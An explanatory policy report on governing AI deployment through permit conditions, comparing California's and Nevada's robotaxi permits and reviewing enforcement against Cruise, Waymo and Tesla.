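# Governing AI deployment through existing permits and licenses

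## What is a permit condition, and what can it control?

A permit is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Physicians need one to practice, insurers to sell policies, taxi companies to carry passengers, and developers to build. Most of these requirements are much older than the AI systems now used in the same fields, so a company that wants to run driverless taxis, or an insurer that wants to set prices with software, is already regulated by a public body that can attach terms to its permit. A permit condition is a term that the holder must meet to get or keep the permit, such as a limit on the streets where a vehicle may drive or a duty to report crashes.

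"Permit" here also covers licenses, certificates and approvals. American lawyers often use "license" as the broad term instead. The federal *Administrative Procedure Act*, which sets the procedures that federal agencies must follow, uses "license" to cover permits, certificates, registrations, charters and any "other form of permission" (National Archives text). The choice of term doesn't affect anything that follows.

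### From prohibition to permission

A legislature forbids an activity to anyone without permission and authorizes an agency, board, commission or city department (the licensing body) to grant it. The law that gives the licensing body this power and sets its limits is called the enabling statute. The licensing body decides who gets permission and on what terms. If a permit holder breaks those terms, the body can suspend or revoke the permit, and the prohibition applies to that holder again.

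Much of a condition's force comes from how it is enforced. A licensing body only has to show that the holder broke a term, whereas a prosecutor has to prove an offense and a plaintiff has to prove an injury. The body usually gives notice and the chance of a hearing first, but it can then take away the holder's right to operate.

California's law on driverless cars follows this pattern. According to the legislative digest in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), existing law lets a properly licensed driver operate such a car for testing if the company meets certain requirements. For any other operation on public roads, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must first approve an application from the manufacturer. The same law directs the department to write regulations, which contain most of the conditions.

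The law professor Richard Epstein attacked this arrangement in the 1990s. He argued that it inverts the proper order, because the state first forbids everything and then sells back the freedom to act on whatever terms an official prefers. Biber and Ruhl (2014) wrote the main scholarly reply, *The Permit Power Revisited*. They conceded that the power is vast, open to abuse and little studied, but called most of the critique an incomplete caricature of how permitting works.

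*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016), a shorter version of the article, defines a permit by six features. A statute must confer the power to issue it, expressly or by implication, and an administrative body must exercise that power. The body must have discretion, and courts must be able to review its decision. The decision must affirmatively allow an act that a statute would otherwise prohibit. Anything with all six features is a permit, whatever its label. The Administrative Conference of the United States used nearly the same wording in its advice to federal agencies (*Adoption of Recommendations*, 2015).

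A licensing body's discretion lets it write terms for machines the legislature never anticipated, though the enabling statute and the Constitution both limit what it may demand. It can attach conditions only where a statute prohibits carrying out an activity without permission, however risky the software is.

### A person, a firm, an activity or a site

Permits attach to different things, and the thing determines what the licensing body can ask about.

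A medical license belongs to a person. If a physician uses an AI system to draft a diagnosis, the medical board has authority over the physician who signs it but no direct authority over the company that built the system. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that a license certifies human judgment, and that licensing law has no way to describe what the license certifies when the substance of the work came from somewhere else. The paper suggests, among other fixes, credentials that certify a particular AI-assisted workflow and credentials that make the holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign. Both rely on a human as the regulator's point of contact, so neither works when no human is involved.

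To sell insurance, an insurer needs a state license called a certificate of authority. Because the state issues this license to the firm as a whole, the regulator can ask the company about the models it uses to price policies or sort claims, including models it bought from someone else.

A robotaxi company in California needs the DMV's approval for the vehicle and must also satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the activity of carrying passengers for money. The law firm Covington noted in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the DMV's new rules did not change the commission's separate requirements. Companies often need more than one permit, and the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* expressly warns that a DMV permit does not replace any other permit a company may need.

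A data center's owner may need a building permit, an air permit for backup generators, and a grid connection on terms approved by a utility commission. Conditions on these approvals can control noise, emissions, water use and electricity demand. They control the AI models inside the building only very indirectly, since the same servers could train a language model one month and serve video the next.

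### The main kinds of condition

California's 2026 rules for commercial driverless service contain nearly every kind of condition, so they make a convenient set of examples.

The most familiar permit conditions limit a system's scope, meaning where, when, how fast or in what numbers it may operate. For an automated vehicle, the scope is called the operational design domain, which covers the places, speeds, weather and hours in which the maker designed the vehicle to drive. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to state this domain and certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside it. A medical regulator could similarly limit an AI system to a list of drugs, or to adult patients.

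A permit's scope can expand in stages, with the holder starting small, collecting evidence and applying for more. In California, a maker of ordinary-sized cars can apply for commercial service only after testing with a safety driver and then without one, with 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Fatal crashes are far too rare for 50,000 miles of testing to measure their rate, so the requirement works better as a screen for obvious incompetence than as proof of safety. The department also asks for a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

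Human review lets a person intervene before the system's actions have consequences. The person may sit in the driver's seat, answer a vehicle's request for help from a remote office, or, in medicine or insurance, check a decision before it takes effect. The value of review depends on whether the reviewer has the time, information and authority to disagree, so a condition may also cover reviewers' training and qualifications, as California's does for remote staff.

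Reporting conditions require permit holders to keep providing information after the permit is issued. Their usefulness depends largely on what they count. California used to require a report every time a test vehicle dropped out of autonomous mode. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department ended this requirement because the figures offered no meaningful insight into safety, since they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies now report failures that stop the system from driving reliably, along with collisions, miles traveled and vehicles stuck in traffic lanes.

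A permit can also require insurance, although this is a cruder tool. A manufacturer testing autonomous vehicles in California must show that it can pay $5 million in judgments, which protects people the vehicles might injure. If the manufacturer buys a policy to meet this requirement, the insurer also has a reason to examine the risk, because its own money is at stake.

Finally, the licensing body may keep the power to stop or limit the activity. California's DMV can cut a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a human test driver back in the vehicle, without suspending the whole permit. These partial measures are probably more useful than they look, because an agency that can only revoke a permit may hesitate to do so when thousands of people ride the service. Some stopping powers also work much faster than any hearing. When an emergency official marks off an area, a company has two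 minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

### Individual review and standard terms

A licensing agency can examine applicants one at a time, or it can write one set of terms for everyone in a class. Biber and Ruhl call these specific and general permits. An activity that requires a specific permit is forbidden until the agency approves it, while an activity covered by a general permit is lawful until the agency withdraws approval.

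| | Specific permit | General permit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's work before anyone applies | Write the procedure and the standards for decisions | Assess the harms of the whole class, publish the terms, take public comment |
| Agency's work for each holder | Review the evidence, negotiate terms, issue an order, perhaps defend it in court | Little or none, unless something goes wrong |
| Applicant's cost | A long application, legal fees, delay | Nothing, or a short notice to the agency |
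| What the agency learns | A lot about each holder | Little; sometimes not even who the holders are |

Biber and Ruhl observe that much of the expense of a specific permit is fixed, so it weighs most on small firms, and that a company that has been through the process once finds it easier the next time. Strict individual review can therefore protect the established companies it was meant to regulate. General permits avoid much of this problem, but the agency gets less information and the public often loses its chance to object to a particular project.

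Biber and Ruhl base their rule of thumb on how much harm an activity could do and how much that harm varies from case to case. They recommend general permits when both are low, specific permits when both are high, and something in between for mixed cases. The agency then adjusts for other considerations, such as the burden on small businesses and the need for new information. They warn against choosing general permits merely because industry resists anything stricter.

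In-between designs already exist. The US Army Corps of Engineers issues nationwide permits for filling wetlands, and the Administrative Conference of the United States notes that some require the developer to submit detailed plans and wait for approval. *General Permits* (Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette, 2016) accepts the theory behind such permits but argues that environmental agencies such as the Corps often abuse them. Two of the three writers were attorneys at an environmental law group, so they were not neutral, but the worry is reasonable because an understaffed agency has an incentive to apply standard terms to cases they don't fit well.

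Every car in a fleet may run the same driving software, which removes the variation between drivers, but a single flaw can then appear in every car on the same day. Because Biber and Ruhl's test counts cumulative harm as well as harm in the single case, copying an AI system lowers its position on the scale of variance and raises it on the scale of risk. This suggests combining common standards for the software with individual review of the setting. California's rules take roughly this approach, with the same requirements for every manufacturer and separately approved roads, speeds and hours for each permit.

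### Statutes, regulations, contracts and waivers

Other legal instruments can contain the same words as a permit condition and work quite differently.

A statute binds everyone it covers, and only the legislature can change it. An agency writes a general regulation, which also applies to a whole class of people, whether or not they hold permits. Federal law distinguishes writing a regulation, which it calls "rule making", from licensing, which includes the "conditioning of a license" and ends in an order addressed to a particular party. In practice the categories overlap. Many of California's terms for driverless cars are regulations in form, but they work as permit conditions because a company that does not meet them cannot get a permit, or can lose the one it has.

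A company that refuses a permit condition cannot lawfully operate for anyone. The government has less power in a procurement contract, where it is a customer. A city buying an AI system for its hospitals can insist on audits and human review, but the vendor can refuse, lose the sale and keep selling to everyone else.

Unlike a permit condition, a temporary waiver lifts a rule that would otherwise apply. The leading example in AI is Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements, which relax stated rules for one AI product for a limited time. Waivers and permits still overlap, because a waiver normally has terms of its own. Under Biber and Ruhl's test, a waiver is a permit if an official has discretion to grant it, a court can review the decision, and a statute would otherwise forbid the activity. In most cases, the main difference is the expiry date. When a waiver ends, the ordinary rule returns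 automatically, whereas a California deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company hands it back.

### Alignment from the outside

Here, alignment means getting a deployed AI system to behave as the public and its users intend. Researchers mostly pursue it through training, whereas a permit condition controls how the system is deployed. If a driverless car handles fog badly, the DMV can keep it off the road in fog, which makes the public safer immediately even though the software is no better. The condition also gives the company a commercial reason to improve the software, but leaves it to decide how.

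*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they are running, makes a similar distinction. One of its enforcement tools is a private version of the permit, in which a cloud platform gives model access only to identified customers, on documented terms, and can revoke it. Other proposals, by contrast, would license AI development itself. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes one such scheme, under which a developer would have to demonstrate safety through testing and threat modeling (working out in advance how a system could cause harm) and get government clearance for both development and sale.

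Regulators can still use a deployment permit to examine the model. California requires each safety case to cover "artificial intelligence safety", which the California DMV explains as the risks unique to machine learning. The department doesn't prescribe a single standard, but manufacturers must state the standards and methods they used and describe how their evidence supports the case. The department may bring in outside experts to help judge it. The department can therefore reject a system because of what it learns about the model, without telling the company how to train it.

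Permits are weakest at controlling changes made after approval. The California DMV lists seven changes for which a company must file an amended application and wait for approval, including new areas, different hours, a new vehicle model and a rise of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed. Retraining the driving software is not on the list. A company could apparently run substantially different software on the same streets under the old permit, although the department can suspend the permit immediately if the new software has autonomous functions that the company never disclosed.

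## How do state permits set the terms for driverless cars?

A robotaxi company needs two permits in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first decides whether and where the company's vehicles may drive themselves on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates electricity and gas companies, then decides whether the company may carry paying passengers in them. Nevada divides the work in a similar way but requires companies to prove much less before their first ride. The two states ruled on large robotaxi expansions within a week of each other in August 2026, so their terms make a good comparison.

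### The road permit

The DMV issues permits in three stages. The first lets a company test anywhere in the state with a trained driver behind the wheel, who must watch the road and the vehicle and be ready to take over at once. The second lets the company test with nobody in the driver's seat, and the third, the deployment permit, lets it open the vehicle to the public. From the second stage on, the company must stay inside an operational design domain that the DMV has approved and posted online.

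Under its April 2026 rules, the California DMV requires companies to complete two testing phases before they can apply to run a commercial driverless service. Each phase requires at least 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for vehicles with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more. The state had previously barred autonomous vehicles that heavy from its roads. A robotaxi company therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can apply, and a driverless trucking company needs at least a million.

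A statistical rule of thumb is that if a vehicle covers *n* miles without a certain kind of crash, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of such crashes is below about 3 per *n* miles. So 50,000 miles without a crash rules out a rate worse than about one per 17,000 miles, a little more than the average American drives in a year, and 500,000 miles rules out a rate worse than about one per 167,000. The higher minimum for trucks seems sensible, since a truck can do much more damage. But the calculation assumes that the software stayed the same throughout the test. Developers usually keep changing it, so the early miles may have been driven by a version that is no longer in use.

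The safety case must make up for this with engineering arguments. Companies must describe the case but need not submit all of the evidence behind it, which the California DMV calls potentially "highly technical and voluminous". DMV reviewers therefore start from the company's own account of that evidence. The department also deleted the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, because manufacturers must keep refining the document throughout the system's life.

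The DMV also loosened its rules for trucks in response to industry comments. It had planned to make operators of driverless trucks submit every local road they would use, but dropped the idea after companies objected that the lists would be a burden to maintain. Heavy trucks still may not drive themselves on local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road lies on a direct route between places such as distribution centers, fueling stations and freight terminals. Instead of route lists, the department says it will rely on the safety case, on data that companies file monthly or quarterly, and on a new power to demand information about particular incidents. Giving up some control in advance for closer monitoring afterward is worthwhile only if the department's staff have time to study the information they receive.

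Testing permits last two years. When the DMV approves a change to the operating terms of a driverless testing permit, the two years start again, so a company that keeps expanding may rarely face an ordinary renewal. The department says it receives enough data, both with each change and between changes, to judge safety.

To approve deployment, the DMV must find that the application contains everything the rules require and be satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. Most of its discretion lies in the second finding.

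### The passenger permit

The California Public Utilities Commission regulates robotaxi companies as charter-party carriers, a legal category that also includes limousine services. It runs a pilot program, in which companies can't charge fares, and a deployment program, in which they can. Each program has one version with a safety driver and one without. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) oversees safety on the road, the commission concentrates on whether a company has its DMV permits and on issues specific to carrying passengers.

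These issues exist because a human taxi driver does much more than drive. The driver makes sure that the right person gets in, helps someone who can't see the car, and deals with a stranger who tries to open the door. A company that removes the driver has to explain, in a document called a Passenger Safety Plan, who or what will do these things instead. The plan must cover at least the following:

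- how the company will limit risks to people riding without a driver, and prevent and respond to assault or harassment if strangers share a ride
- how it will respond to danger inside or outside the vehicle, such as a hostile person
- how passengers will learn about the technology and the safety procedures, and how they will find, enter and leave the right car safely
- how they can reach the company during a ride and get a prompt, complete answer
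- what the company will do with comments and complaints
- how all of this will work for passengers with disabilities, including limited mobility and impaired vision

A company applies for driverless deployment by advice letter, a type of filing that the commission borrowed from its regulation of utilities. The first application is a Tier 3 letter. Staff review it and draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote. If a later change would "materially affect the approaches" in the company's original safety plan, the company must file a Tier 2 letter with a revised plan. Staff can approve a Tier 2 letter on their own.

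Staff have this power only because their task is narrow. Under the commission's general rules, staff may handle a Tier 2 letter when the commission has already authorized the kind of action it requests, and they need only decide "as a technical matter" whether the request falls within that authorization. The commissioners set the policy once, and staff apply it to each new city or vehicle.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has been through the process four times. Its first letter, in December 2022, covered San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County, and the commissioners approved it in August 2023. The second, in January 2024, added parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula. Staff approved it that March, several opponents asked the commissioners to review the decision, and the commissioners upheld it in June. The third extended service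 to San José in spring 2025, and no vote was needed.

### Waymo's fourth advice letter

On November 21, 2025, the DMV approved a much larger operating area and a new vehicle, the Ojai, for Waymo. Waymo filed Advice Letter 4 with the commission on January 28, 2026. The request covered Sacramento, San Diego, and more of Los Angeles and the Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026).

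Anyone may respond to an advice letter within 20 days. Twenty-nine groups and individuals supported Waymo, including organizations for blind people, chambers of commerce and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. The only two protests came from San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab advisory committee. The agency feared that stalled cars would block streets and trolley tracks, and cited a power outage in San Francisco the previous December. Both protesters said the service would harm the taxi trade and objected to the lack of local control.

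Commission staff could not act on any of these objections. The commission's rules allow a protest only on a few grounds, such as defective notice, a conflict with a statute or earlier order, or a material error or omission in the company's filing. A protester can also argue that the request needs a formal hearing or is unjust, unless this would reopen something the commission has already decided. Staff said that the DMV is responsible for whether the cars drive safely on public roads, and that competition with taxis and local control are matters for the commission's separate rulemaking on driverless passenger service.

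Waymo pointed out in its reply that neither protester had challenged the safety plan itself. An objector who had identified an omission in the plan would have had a better chance, because that is one of the permitted grounds. Limiting the grounds favors opponents who know the procedure well over those with the most to lose.

Staff could still ask their own questions, and on May 1 they asked Waymo for more information on how it kept children from riding alone and how it protected riders during operational disruptions. The second subject was close to what the transit agency had raised, but the commission is not responsible for a trolley stuck behind cars that stall in a power cut, only for the passengers inside them.

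Waymo answered on May 15 with a supplement to its letter. California account holders must be at least 18, but a parent can still put a child into a car that an adult has ordered. Waymo described its age requirement at sign-up, how it detects and deals with children in the vehicle, how it enforces its terms of service, and what it does once it identifies a child riding alone. For disruptions, it described its incident response teams, the changes it makes to operations, and how it communicates with riders. Staff opened a shorter protest period, which brought eight more responses and no protests.

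Staff approved the letter on August 14, about six and a half months after the original filing, and Waymo could begin charging for driverless rides in the new areas that day. They found that the supplement was "responsive" to their request and that the plan was "complete relative to the requirements" of the commission's 2020 decision on deployment. Both findings are about the documents. Staff didn't say they had tested the child-detection system or counted how many children ride alone, and the rules don't require them to do either.

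Still, the condition made Waymo write down procedures that it might otherwise have kept informal, and the company has to file again before making operational changes that materially affect them. The commission's staff can also compare the written plan with what the company does when something goes wrong. Their review was probably most useful where they asked about a specific failure, since a company can easily satisfy a general requirement to "minimize risk" with general promises.

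### The commission's proposed changes

The rulemaking to which staff referred the San Diego protesters produced a draft on September 4, when Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026). The draft has no legal effect unless the commissioners vote to approve it, and the earliest they could do so was October 8. It is unclear whether they have approved it.

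Part of the draft covers exemptions from General Order 157-E, the rulebook for charter-party carriers, which was written for cars with drivers. It requires a 19-point inspection that covers windshield wipers, rearview mirrors and front-seat adjustment. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had to get an exemption because its vehicle has none of these. In the pilot program, staff can grant an exemption for up to 12 months and renew it once, although pilots often last longer than that. In the deployment program, the commission must issue an order for every exemption, even though nobody has contested one.

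Baker's draft would apply the inspection rules only to equipment that a vehicle has, unless state or federal law requires the missing item. Staff could approve two other routine exemptions, one for vehicles that belong to a carrier's parent company and one for pilot vehicles with manufacturer's plates. An exemption would last as long as the carrier kept its authorization and the relevant facts stayed materially the same. If those facts changed, the carrier would have to submit a new application, as Zoox suggested, which would give staff a chance to refuse. Waymo had suggested requiring only that the carrier notify the commission.

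The draft would also require more companies to disclose their operational design domain publicly. Within the commission's programs, only companies in driverless deployment have to do this now. The draft would extend the requirement to driverless pilots and to deployment with a safety driver. Each company would provide a map, a list of cities and counties, hours of operation, road types, weather conditions and the range of speeds. It would have to update this information within one business day after the DMV approved a change.

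Tesla and several other companies said that the DMV's review and records were enough, and Tesla argued that an operational design domain contains trade secrets. Local governments, airports and taxi drivers wanted broader disclosure. Under the draft, the public would get the basic limits but none of the technical information behind them. The new disclosure duty would not cover pilots with a safety driver, and the DMV does not post operating areas for testing with a safety driver, so the public would still not learn where those cars operate.

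The companies also got what they wanted on attestations. New entrants must file a 30-day attestation, meant to ensure that a fleet has experience on California roads before it carries passengers. Los Angeles's transportation department proposed requiring another when a company adds a new type of road, such as freeways, but the draft rejects this for carriers that already have experience on the road. The city's proposal looks better after November 11, when the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept entering construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Thirty more days of driving might not have exposed the problem, but experience on city streets clearly did not show how the cars would behave on freeways.

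For a new vehicle in driverless deployment, the draft would require a Tier 2 letter with proof of DMV approval, a revised safety plan and a revised plan for informing passengers and getting their consent. It postpones larger questions about vehicles without steering wheels or pedals, citing limited data on their passenger risks. Baker also left the rules on children riding alone for a later decision, so staff were questioning Waymo on that subject before the commission had finished writing its policy.

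### Nevada's permit for Tesla

Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles, like California's, handles driving technology, but it relies on self-certification, according to Asianet Newsable. Tesla completed that process before seeking permission to carry paying passengers. The Nevada Transportation Authority, which also regulates moving companies and tow trucks, grants that permission.

The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026), dated June 5, describes Tesla's request to run up to 5,000 vehicles in the first 12 months across Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, and at two airports. On July 27, the authority issued an interim order that allowed ten. The Next Web's *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxis and Nevada granted 10* gives most of the order's terms. On August 20, the commissioners voted unanimously to allow the full 5,000, in an approval that replaced the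 interim order, as EVwire reported.

| Term | Interim order, July 27 | Full approval, August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | At most 10 vehicles | Up to 5,000 in the first 12 months |
| Area | The Las Vegas Strip corridor, within a map that the authority approves | Clark County, within an approved operational design domain |
| Speed | No passenger trips on roads with limits above 45 mph | No figure in the authority's announcement |
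| Airport | No pickups at Harry Reid International or within a quarter-mile of it without the airport's consent and other approvals | Airport inside the approved area, but no service without the county aviation department's consent |
| Human supervision | "Appropriate human supervision" under an engineering society's standards | Not among the announced terms |
| Reports | Crashes, security incidents, system failures and disabled vehicles, within five working days | Crashes and other events, as state law requires |
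| Other duties | Mark each car "Robotaxi" and tell riders before each trip that it is driverless | File inspection documents, proof of insurance and rates; give first responders a 24-hour contact |

The right-hand column comes from the announcement by the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026), which also requires Tesla to get approval before changing its operating area or parameters. Tesla receives the permit only when staff confirm that it has met the conditions, and it must then start service within 120 days.

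The announcement gives no reason for the number 5,000. In *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (Gioino, 2026), a spokesperson said only that ten was an interim capacity and that a later hearing would decide on the full request. Gioino suggested that the authority was following the approach it took with Zoox, which began in Las Vegas in 2025 with a limit of 65 vehicles and no fares. The authority raised Zoox's limit to 100 and allowed fares in July 2026, after the company had carried passengers there for months.

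That plausibly explains the ten cars, but not what happened next. Zoox got a somewhat larger fleet after a long period of operation, whereas Tesla's fleet limit rose 500-fold in 24 days. The day before the vote, Gioino reported that there was still no word on when Tesla's rides would start, so the ten-car stage can hardly have produced evidence about how the service performed. The stage resembles California's staged permits, but the authority seems to have treated it as a stopgap until the commissioners met.

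On the same day, the authority also approved Waymo and Uber's subsidiary Aviari Services, each with a ceiling of 1,000 vehicles. All three companies received the ceiling they had requested. Tesla's may not restrict it at all, since one of its engineers told the commissioners that Tesla would be "extremely happy" to have about 2,500 vehicles in Nevada within a year. A ceiling on fleet size can keep a fault from spreading while the regulator learns, but only if it is lower than the number of cars the company would otherwise run.

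Nevada's statute explains much of this, and the best account of it is in the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026), which includes an order in Aviari's case. A group of Las Vegas taxi companies had asked for a hearing and to take part as a party. They pointed out that Clark County has about 3,530 authorized taxis, roughly half the number of robotaxis the three applicants wanted in total. They also argued that the authority had a duty to regulate all carriers fairly, and cited safety problems at Waymo and Tesla.

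Vaughn Hartung, the authority's chairman, denied both requests on August 14. The law on autonomous vehicle companies bars the authority from applying the state's older motor carrier law to them, and both the limit on taxis and the duty of fair regulation come from that older law. On safety, he wrote that another operator's record is not a criterion for a first permit. The authority must issue the permit within 30 days if the application is complete and the applicant meets the statutory requirements. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for requirements for the driving technology.

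It's fair to say that other companies' failures prove little about Aviari. But the taxi companies had made a similar argument against Waymo's own application, citing a recall of nearly 3,900 Waymo cars after some had driven into closed highway work zones. The authority also denied that petition in July. Four months later, California's DMV restricted Waymo's permit over the same kind of failure.

Hartung reasons much like the California staff who turned away San Diego's transit agency. In both states, the body that licenses passenger service considers the quality of the driving another agency's responsibility. After two phases of testing and a review of the safety case, California's DMV must be satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. Nevada instead relies mostly on the company's own certification before service begins, along with vehicle inspections, and afterward on crash reports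 and the threat of suspension. Companies can enter the market much more easily in Nevada, but the state learns less about the system before the public rides in it.

### What the operating data can show

Permits also give regulators data. California's DMV now collects data on hard braking, in addition to the mileage, collisions, system failures and stuck vehicles that companies must report. The utilities commission adopted new reporting requirements for its pilot and deployment programs in November 2024. When it first allowed driverless deployment, the commission promised a later rulemaking to evaluate the data and revise its rules. Baker's draft is part of that rulemaking.

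So far these data don't support a general verdict on safety. The DMV's new measures date only from April 2026, and the department is phasing in some of its rules over several months. The older reports of test vehicles dropping out of autonomous mode, which the department has abandoned, can't make up for the short record. Some of the new measures also apply to only one stage of a company's progress. The system-failure count covers cases in which a test driver takes over after a malfunction, while the count of stuck vehicles covers only cars without a driver. When a company removes its test drivers, the first count stops and the second begins, and the two can't be compared directly.

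Longer records would help show whether the cars are safe, but not whether the permit conditions made them safe. To measure a condition's effect, a researcher has to compare the crash rate under that condition with the rate the same cars would have had without it. Permit data include only the first rate, because every company that lawfully runs driverless cars in California does so under conditions.

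Measuring how permits affect robotaxi safety requires an estimate of the crash rate without them, and the obvious comparisons all have problems. Human drivers use every road in all weather, while a robotaxi stays within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to handle, so a low crash rate may partly reflect easier driving. A company's own earlier record comes from older software. Companies that reach the deployment stage have passed the DMV's screening, but they might well have been more careful than the others even without it.

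It is hard to measure a permit condition's effect by comparing states, even though a company can run similar cars under different rules in Phoenix and Los Angeles, because companies don't keep their operations in each state separate. California's freeway restriction in November could have provided a useful test, because it applied only to Waymo's cars in that state. But Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, which left no comparison group. The restriction may well have made people in other states safer too, but that benefit wouldn't appear as a difference between California and everywhere else.

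A licensing body could learn more by staggering its approvals. When a company asks to expand into a dozen similar districts, for example, the DMV could open a randomly chosen half first and keep the stricter terms in the rest for several months. Serious crashes would still be too rare to compare between the two groups, but hard braking and stuck vehicles are probably common enough, and companies already have to report both.

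## What happens when a permit holder breaks the terms?

Since 2023, California's DMV has taken Cruise's driverless cars off the road, threatened to stop Tesla from selling cars for a month, and barred Waymo from freeways. The California Public Utilities Commission also fined Cruise over the crash that led to its suspension, which makes it possible to compare how the two penalties affected the company.

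### The Cruise suspension

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an unidentified vehicle hit a woman in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, traveling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but the software had failed to recognize that she was under the car.

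Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day and showed them video from the car's cameras. The video ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage, and received it on October 13. Cruise gave the utilities commission a similar account by telephone. In a declaration the California Public Utilities Commission (2023) placed on the record, a staff member recalled a Cruise representative saying the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. The representative did not mention the 20 feet and offered no video.

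On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. The rules then in force, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, normally required 30 days' written notice, but the department used an exception for urgent risks to safety. It suspended the deployment permit on two separate grounds: that the vehicles' performance showed they weren't safe for the public, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. So the department could have defended the suspension on the crash alone, even if Cruise had shown the full video on the first day.

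The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension. To have it lifted, Cruise had to satisfy the department that it had fixed the problems. The company had five days to ask for a hearing, and the DMV had to hold one within 21 days of the request. In the meantime, police could impound any driverless Cruise car found on the road, but the company could go on testing with safety drivers.

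The suspension took effect immediately, but it came 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the DMV received the full video. An emergency power doesn't help much until the agency has the facts to justify using it.

Cruise's permission to carry passengers lapsed automatically with its DMV permit. On December 1, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise proposed a settlement in January and asked for alternative dispute resolution, a negotiation outside the formal hearing. The California Public Utilities Commission (2024) refused because Cruise was the only party to that part of the case and had no one to negotiate with.

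Cruise then raised its offer to the legal maximum of $112,500, and the commission accepted it in June 2024. The penalty was $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise also agreed to send collision reports to the commission and to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The commission still kept Cruise's passenger permit suspended and gave no date for restoring it, according to NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*.

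### How much did the suspension cause?

The suspension ended Cruise's driverless service in California. Two days later, Cruise chose to stop its driverless cars in every other state too, where the DMV had no authority. It probably would not have done so that week without the California order.

The federal actions followed from the crash and from what Cruise told federal officials about it, so they could have happened even if California had never suspended anything. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. In September 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine.

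General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, almost 14 months after the suspension, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to build the business. By then it had spent roughly $10 billion on Cruise. Cruise was in trouble before October 2023, though people sometimes blame the regulator for Cruise's failure. Hull and Welch (2023), in *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*, reported that the order followed a series of high-profile accidents. That August, the DMV had persuaded Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire truck. Cruise was also testing again with safety drivers in Arizona and Texas during 2024, so General Motors could have continued.

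But the suspension kept Cruise out of its main market for over a year while Waymo expanded there, so some of the competition that General Motors cited resulted from the suspension. The suspension seems to have been one important cause of the exit, but nobody can say whether General Motors would have kept funding Cruise without it.

### The Tesla marketing case

Tesla's case involved the ordinary licenses a company needs to make and sell cars. A driver must supervise Tesla's driver-assistance features at all times, so customers can use them without the permits that apply to driverless cars. The DMV could still act on how Tesla described the features, because state law bars licensed manufacturers and dealers from misleading advertising.

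From May 2021, Tesla marketed its driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability." It also told buyers that the system was designed to make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat, which the cars could not do. The DMV filed accusations against both of Tesla's licenses in November 2023. An administrative law judge, who hears disputes between agencies and license holders, held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and sided with the department. The judge said the name Autopilot belonged to a "long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers (Electrek, 2026).

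The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The California DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), issued on December 16. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing license, so Tesla's factory could keep operating. It also gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer license would be suspended. (Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) gives the delay as 90 days.) The department's director, Steve Gordon, said Tesla could take "simple steps" to resolve the matter.

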